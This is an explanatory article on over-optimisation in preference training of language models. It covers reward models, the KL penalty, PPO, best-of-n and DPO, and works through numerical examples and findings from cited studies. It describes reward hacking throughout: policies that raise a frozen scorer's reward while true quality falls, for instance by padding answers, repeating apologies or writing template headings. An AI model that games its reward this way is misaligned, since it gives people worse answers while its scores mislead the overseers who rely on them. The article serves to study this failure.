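# How a trained policy exploits out-of-distribution responses when the reference model is held fixed

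## What is being trained, what is held fixed, and what counts as out of distribution?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements, made by people or AI systems, about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone. In the usual version, they use the judgements to build an automatic scorer, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Normally no new judgements are collected during this adjustment, and the scorer stays fixed while the language model changes. The model can therefore start producing responses unlike any that the judges saw, and the scores for those responses may be wrong. Training that keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls is called over-optimisation. The usual safeguard is a penalty for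 departing from a fixed reference model, which is usually a copy of the language model from just before the adjustment began.

The model being trained is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A static preference signal is a source of preference information that stays fixed while the policy trains, such as a scoring model, an AI judge or a file of comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists preference training as one of three kinds of training that developers use after pre-training, along with instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

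### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a recipe that much later work follows. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model outputs for the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. The team used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next-word prediction.

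To get from "this one is better" to a number, the recipe needs an assumption about how judgements arise. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. Training the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other. These comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.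 Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into groups and tested reward models on a group left out of training. The models predicted which output these labellers preferred 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. Labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, which left little room for improvement. These percentages measure accuracy on outputs that labellers had judged, so they don't show how accurate the reward models would be on outputs from a policy that had not yet been trained.

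### The objective and its optimum

The policy then trains to raise the reward model's score, which is the proxy reward, while paying for distance from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the policy often produces responses the reference model rarely would. A larger weight $\beta$ on the divergence holds the policy closer to the reference model.

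This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Both terms are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they combine into a single average: the reward minus beta times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the quantity to average becomes the log ratio minus $r/\beta$. Now move the reward inside the logarithm as $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the constant $Z(x)$ that makes the result sum to one over all responses. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

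$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two arguments are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of reward over beta, and renormalise.

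Most of what follows about exploitation relies on this formula. When beta is very large, the multipliers all approach 1 and the policy stays close to the reference model. When beta is near zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response. In between, the effect of a reward difference depends on its size relative to beta. If the reference model makes one response a hundred times less likely than another, the trained policy makes them equally likely when the first response's reward is higher by $\beta \ln 100$, about 4.6 beta. A language model gives every string of words some probability, however small, so the exponential can make any response likely if its reward is high enough.

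The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, and real networks trained for a finite time do not match the formula exactly. Rafailov and colleagues compared several methods over 22 training runs in an experiment on generating positive film reviews. Two methods with this same objective achieved different rewards at the same KL divergence.

### PPO, GRPO and best-of-n

Ouyang and colleagues optimised the objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. An update then makes responses with high resulting scores more likely. The data are on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates them. PPO also clips each update to keep the policy close to its recent version. Unlike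 the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the fixed reference model, clipping limits only how fast the policy changes, because the version it compares against is updated along with the policy.

PPO uses a second network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces this network by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each response's score with the group's average.

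Best-of-n involves no policy training. A fixed model generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that one can still measure the KL divergence between the selected responses and another policy, which makes best-of-n a fair baseline for trained policies. It uses a lot of compute at inference, since every query requires generating $n$ responses.

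### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the formula for the optimum also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

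$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every comparison has equal weight in the update. Each update pushes the preferred response's probability up and the other's down, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly.

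DPO needs no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy during training, so it takes much less compute than PPO. It learns preferences from a fixed dataset of comparisons, and its loss has no term for responses outside that dataset.

### Which parts are frozen

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Where the responses come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy and value function | Reward model, reference model | Current policy |
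| GRPO | Policy | Reward model, reference model | Current policy |
| DPO | Policy | Comparisons, reference model | The file of comparisons |
| Best-of-n | Nothing | Reward model, sampling model | Sampling model |

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes the policy as the only part of the objective that varies, with the reward model and the reference model as fixed functions of prompt and response. Lambert explains that because the reference model is frozen in DPO, one can compute and store its probabilities for the whole dataset before training, then never load it again.

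Ouyang and colleagues say that developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. Most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies, though some came from PPO policies. The reward model still stayed fixed within each round of policy training.

### Three distributions

Saying that a policy has gone "out of distribution" doesn't specify which of three distributions it has left. The comparison distribution is the source of the responses shown to judges. The reference distribution is what the reference model would write. The policy distribution is what the current policy writes, and it is the only one that changes during training.

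In the textbook account, the SFT model generates the response pairs that judges compare, then serves as the reference model, and a copy of it becomes the initial policy. Under that assumption, Rafailov and colleagues' rationale for the KL penalty is clear: it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. But the penalty depends only on the policy and the reference model, not on the distribution of responses that judges compared. The rationale therefore holds to the extent that the reference model's responses resemble the compared ones.

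The responses in preference data often do not come from the reference model. In the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the compared summaries came from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. For dialogue they used 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unknown large language model. They had no SFT model for this task, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred responses. They describe this as a way to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the data. It probably does, though the model was fine-tuned on only the preferred half of the data. More recent practice can depart further from the textbook method. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and the dispreferred ones from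 the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so neither response in a pair came from the model being trained.

An out-of-distribution response is one of a kind that the preference data did not cover, whatever probability the reference model gives it. For example, if the reference model learned from its demonstrations to answer in long bulleted lists, but the judges compared only short paragraphs from some other model, a bulleted list is probable under the reference model and out of distribution for the reward model. Conversely, the preference data may cover polished paragraphs from a much stronger model well, even though they are very improbable under the reference model.

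Almost every response a policy writes is a new string of words, and a reward model is useful only because it generalises to new strings. Whether a response is out of distribution depends on whether the comparisons in the preference data determine how to score the features it combines. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two models are asked who the South African president is. One answers "Jacob Zuma", and the preferred answer, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and cautions that its information may be out of date. A reward model could fit this preference by favouring the correct name, the greater length, or the caution. This pair does not determine how to score a long, cautious, wrong answer, though other pairs may. Coverage, meaning how well the preference data represent the responses a given policy produces, is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on the policy as well as the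 data, so the same dataset can cover the initial policy well and the final one badly.

A policy can produce a response that the preference data doesn't cover even when the prompt appears word for word in that data. When Rafailov and colleagues test their policies out of distribution, they change the inputs instead, giving news articles to a summariser trained on forum posts.

### A worked example

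Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, and only three responses are possible. Response A is accurate. Response B is accurate but misses the main point. Response C is fluent but contains an invented detail. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.

The judges compared only A with B, and chose A 73% of the time, so the reward model sets A at 1 and B at 0. Nobody compared C. The reward model scores it by extrapolation and arrives at 4, where judges would have put it at −1. Applying the formula for the optimum gives:

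| | A | B | C | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Optimum, beta = 2 | 0.559 | 0.339 | 0.102 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Optimum, beta = 1 | 0.457 | 0.168 | 0.375 | 0.89 | 1.96 | 0.08 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.008 | 0.935 | 3.44 | 3.80 | −0.88 |

For beta = 1, response A gets weight $0.49 \times e^{1} = 1.33$, B gets $0.49 \times e^{0} = 0.49$ and C gets $0.02 \times e^{4} = 1.09$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.91, gives the probabilities in the table. Response C becomes more probable than A when beta falls below about 0.94.

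If C had its correct score of −1, the optimum at beta = 0.5 would put 88% on A and less than 0.1% on C. The difference comes entirely from C's score, which no comparison constrained. In general, an overestimate of size $e$ multiplies a response's weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Here the overestimate is 5, so the factor is about 12 at beta = 2, 148 at beta = 1 and 22,000 at beta = 0.5.

The same error affects best-of-n differently, because best-of-n returns C whenever C is among the samples. This happens 8% of the time with four samples and 92% of the time with 128, the number that Rafailov and colleagues used for dialogue.

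In this version, C is rare under the reference model, so the penalty somewhat limits how much probability the optimum gives it. If we swap the reference probabilities of B and C but keep the scores the same, C, the response nobody compared, becomes common, with a reference probability of 0.49. At beta = 2, the strongest penalty in the table, the optimum then puts 81% of its probability on C, up from 10% before the swap, with a KL divergence of only 0.23.

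## How does a policy come to exploit the errors of a frozen reward model?

In the worked example, weakening the penalty moved almost all the probability to response C, which the reward model overrated. The formula for the optimum gives only the end point, which training reaches through many small updates. Each update makes the next more likely to reinforce the same mistake.

### The exploitation loop

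At each update, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. A score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the update depends only on the sum. A response that scores well because the reward model overrates it therefore gains probability just as a good response would. The policy then writes more responses of that kind, so the next update reinforces them more often. The policy's responses become less like the ones judges compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate further to score them. Its parameters never change, but it scores the new responses less accurately.

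Response C started with a probability of 2%. If the policy samples 16 responses per prompt, C appears in 28% of the groups of 16. Once C's probability has reached 10%, it appears in 81% of them.

The policy learns to write bad responses more often when the reward model overrates them, and good responses less often when it underrates them. Training therefore selects for overestimates, even if the reward model's errors average zero over the responses the policy wrote at the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a move toward responses that are poorly represented in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality.

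The formula for the optimum also shows when quality starts to fall. Let $t = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means a weaker penalty, and let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy at that penalty. Write $r$ for the proxy reward and $g$ for the true reward. Differentiating the average true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(g, r)$$

Quality rises as long as the current policy's higher-scoring responses tend to be its better ones. It stops rising when the covariance between $r$ and $g$ reaches zero, and falls if the covariance turns negative. Replacing $g$ with $r$ in the covariance gives the variance of $r$, which is never negative. The proxy reward therefore never falls, even when quality does, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

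A flawed proxy doesn't have to cause a decline in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so picking the best of more samples can't systematically lower quality. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the responses that optimisation selects.

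### Why held-out accuracy does not bound the error

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. Accuracy averages over the whole test set, whereas optimisation searches for the highest scores. Suppose the reward model badly overrates a kind of response that appears once in 10,000 responses. A test set of 10,000 comparisons has 20,000 responses, so it contains about two of this kind, and ranking both wrongly lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10,000 draws at least one of them for 63% of prompts, and returns it if its score is the highest.

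*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how good a reward model can look before a policy exploits its errors. Three responses have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature, giving 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third response is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. Yet on this distribution the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, and the reward correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different responses. Under the formula for the optimum, mean acceptability first rises from 0.74 to 0.86 as beta falls to about 0.035, because the policy stops producing the second response. Mean acceptability then drops to 0.55 at a beta of 0.005 and approaches 0.4 as beta approaches zero.

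*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concluded that a reward model's accuracy alone can be an inadequate predictor of how well a policy performs after optimisation. Accuracy can be even less predictive when the test prompts differ from those later used to judge the policy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of reward differences, which determines how strongly each update changes the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compressed the differences between responses in the ground-truth reward without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but policies trained on it did worse than policies trained on less accurate reward models. This failure comes from a weak training signal rather than from exploitation, but in both cases a developer who picks the most accurate reward model may not get the best policy.

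### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers had met this problem before language models, in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed batch of recorded experience and can't collect more. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named it extrapolation error. The algorithms they studied learn a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The basic update is

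$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the recorded next state, $\gamma$ discounts the future, and $a'$ is the action that the current policy would take in $s'$. The batch may contain no example of $a'$ in that state. In that case $Q(s',a')$ is a guess by the network, and the update copies the guess into the value of the earlier state. Since the policy prefers actions with high estimated values, it tends to pick those for which the guess is too high.

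For their conference talk, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same data. One agent collected the data by acting in the environment, and the other learned only from the recordings. Although both had the same data, the second agent failed because it couldn't discover and correct its errors by acting. When an agent that can act overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a disappointing reward and adds that experience to its data.

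*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) attributes extrapolation error to a mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy produces. It adds that reweighting recorded examples can't solve the problem when the policy chooses actions the dataset doesn't contain, since there are no examples of them to reweight. To address the problem, Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the agent to actions like those in the dataset by training a generative model on the data and choosing among its samples. A follow-up study, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), found extrapolation error in Atari games too, where the agent has only a few possible actions.

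Unlike a value function trained on its own estimates, a frozen reward model scores a whole response at once, so its errors don't spread from state to state. The policy is still drawn to high estimates where there is no data to correct them. Fujimoto and colleagues kept the agent close to the data, while the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, whose responses may or may not resemble the data.

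### Measuring over-optimisation

Most later work builds on the measurement that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project, in place of human judges. Its score, the gold reward, was their measure of true quality, and the policy never trained on it. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment.

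Gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Both methods produced smooth curves when the team plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. With $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants that differ between the two methods, the curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

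Here $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets how quickly the gain wears off. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The formula then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative, $a - b\log d - b$, is zero. This happens at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold reward is $bd$. Gao and colleagues plot their constants without printing the values, so we use $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$ as an illustration. The gold reward below is in standard deviations, with the initial policy at zero.

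| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 7 | 49 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.39 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

More than half of the possible gain comes within the first nat. By 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started, and after that it gets worse. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.34. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, with a gold reward of $a^2/4b$.

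These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for single prompts are much less orderly. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than that of "A sponge".

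Larger proxy reward models gave better results. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed barely better than chance, and repeating the same data four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. Held-out tests can therefore help developers choose between reward models trained on the same kind of data, but developers can't use them to determine how far it is safe to optimise.

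The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, did not over-optimise faster than the smaller one. It started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiment covered only these two sizes.

### What the KL penalty changed

In the remaining experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty. A penalty raised the policy's proxy reward at any given KL divergence but did not measurably raise its gold reward. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on that curve.

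The penalty therefore acted like stopping an unpenalised run early. It can prevent a decline if it holds the policy near the peak, but it doesn't raise the peak, and choosing its weight requires knowing where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that PPO's own limit on update size seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

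KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while barely increasing the divergence.

### Noise alone does not explain the decline

It is tempting to blame the decline on random noise in the reward model. Gao and colleagues work out what noise would do. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward $c$ is then

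$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If gold reward and noise have equal variance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, so the policy always improves, but more slowly than its score suggests. Gold reward fell in the experiments, so another factor must have been involved. One possibility is heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are not vanishingly rare.

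Gao and colleagues favour another explanation, that the relation between proxy and gold reward weakens as the policy leaves the proxy's training distribution. They attribute the constant $b$ mostly to this effect. Their experiments fit this explanation, but they did not measure how far each response was from the training data, so it remains an interpretation.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take the policy

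Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference model, and judges have made $M$ comparisons, then its gain in gold reward is at most

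$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. In this model the data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those yields an average reward.

The KL divergence should grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller divergence wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the divergence that the data can support therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million when $p$ is 1.

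The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict a decline. To show that a policy can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. This proxy gives an average score to a response that nobody compared, and optimising further against it never reduces the expected gold reward. A decline requires a proxy that scores some responses higher than the data justify, as trained reward models do.

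In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the team found the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while $M$ itself explained 57.1%. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which of the two logarithmic forms fits better for this proxy. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better. When $M$ grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, the square root of $\log M$ grows by only 40%. The pattern persisted when the team added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

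There is good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses that the reference model had already generated, without training a policy. Reweighting 8,192 samples can't produce a KL divergence above about 9 nats. Training a policy can produce a much higher divergence, and responses that the reference model would not generate in 8,192 attempts.

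### Rubric rewards and rubric dropout

The same rise and fall appears when the reward comes from a frozen AI judge that grades with a checklist. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, marked as satisfied. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to benchmark questions that it had not trained on. The stronger judge's grade served as the gold score.

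On the medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length. A training judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not produce this pattern, because its score would rise and fall with the gold score. The stronger judge may still make its own errors, which change as the policy changes.

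Yang and colleagues blame the fixed rubric. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and recur across prompts, so a template that satisfies one of them earns reward on many prompts and at every step. Their remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random subset of the criteria at each step. All responses to the same prompt face the same subset, which keeps their scores comparable. The judge is still as fallible, but no single shortcut earns reward every time. Unlike using several reward models at once, rubric dropout requires no extra models.

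| Qwen3-8B, average gold score over steps 400–600 | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak medical score barely changed. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

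The medical gains are also small relative to the variation between runs. Almost every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the medical model with 4 billion parameters, which Yang and colleagues ran twice with 50% dropout. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout, so only one showed the 3-point gain. The 7-point science gain for the larger model is more convincing, though nobody has repeated that run.

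A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping half the criteria independently removes all three only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the shortcut. Block dropout did better than independent dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest difference is again for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and it uses the weaker of the two independent runs.

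### Errors that the data already contain

A reward model can learn exploitable errors even from comparisons that cover the relevant responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned during its own training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies to get high scores until training collapsed.

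Length can lead to either kind of error. Suppose judges compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones really were better. A reward model that learns that longer is always better will overrate a 2,000-word answer. This error comes from missing coverage, and a few comparisons involving very long answers would expose it. Now suppose that judges preferred the longer of two equally good answers. The preference for length is then in the labels, and more comparisons from the same judges will only reinforce it. Held-out accuracy can't reveal it, because the held-out labels contain the same preference. The policy can exploit it from the first update, without writing anything unusual.

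Knowing what a policy exploited doesn't show which kind of error was responsible. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples, while its answers grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. When the reward comes from comparisons, finding the cause of such a drift requires checking whether the data include pairs that differ in length but not in quality, and which answer the judges chose in those pairs.

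Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't detect errors in the labels, because the model that wrote the labels also defines true quality. As an example of such an error, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people giving feedback had seen plenty of examples, so the error came from the difference between what they could see and what they wanted.

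## Why can direct preference optimisation favour responses that nobody compared?

The quality of policies trained with DPO rises and then falls, much as it does with a separate reward model, because the comparisons determine much less about the policy than the formula for the optimum suggests. The exploitation loop can't be the cause, since DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and draws no samples from the policy.

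### What the loss leaves free

Write $u(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the log ratio of a response. The DPO loss for one comparison is then

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If training halves the probability of both responses, each log ratio falls by $\log 2$ and the loss stays the same. The freed probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones receive it.

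In the summarisation example, the reference model gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Judges compared only A with B and chose A 73% of the time. At beta = 1, the average DPO loss is lowest when $u(A) - u(B) = 1$, which makes A 2.72 times as likely as B. Every policy with that ratio has the same loss, including these three:

| A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence | Mean true reward |
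|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.716 | 0.264 | 0.020 | 0.582 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.457 | 0.168 | 0.375 | 0.582 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 3.21 | −0.83 |

The second row is the policy that resulted earlier when the reward model wrongly scored C at 4. The policy in the third row is even worse, and it fits the comparisons equally well.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an even smaller example. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response zero. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss,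 even though it usually produces the response that nobody compared. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) extends the point to datasets in which no response is preferred in one comparison and rejected in another. A policy can minimise the loss on such a dataset by giving the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones any positive probability, however small.

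### The null-space argument

A follow-up by the lead author of the original DPO paper reaches a similar result from contradictory data. In the example of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, one comparison favours $y_1$ over $y_2$, another favours $y_2$ over $y_1$, and no comparison involves $y_3$. With $\Delta = u(y_1) - u(y_2)$, the total loss is

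$$\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}) + \log(1 + e^{\beta\Delta})$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, any policy that makes these two responses equally likely minimises the loss, including both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

In general, the log ratios of all possible responses form a vector $u$, and each comparison is a row $q$ with +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 everywhere else. The loss depends on $u$ only through the products $q \cdot u$, so adding any vector $v$ with $q \cdot v = 0$ for every row leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors make up the null space of the data. In the example, the rows are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), so $v = (-2, -2, c)$ is in the null space for any $c$. Adding it divides the probabilities of both compared responses by $e^2$, about 7.4, with $c$ set so that the probabilities still sum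 to one.

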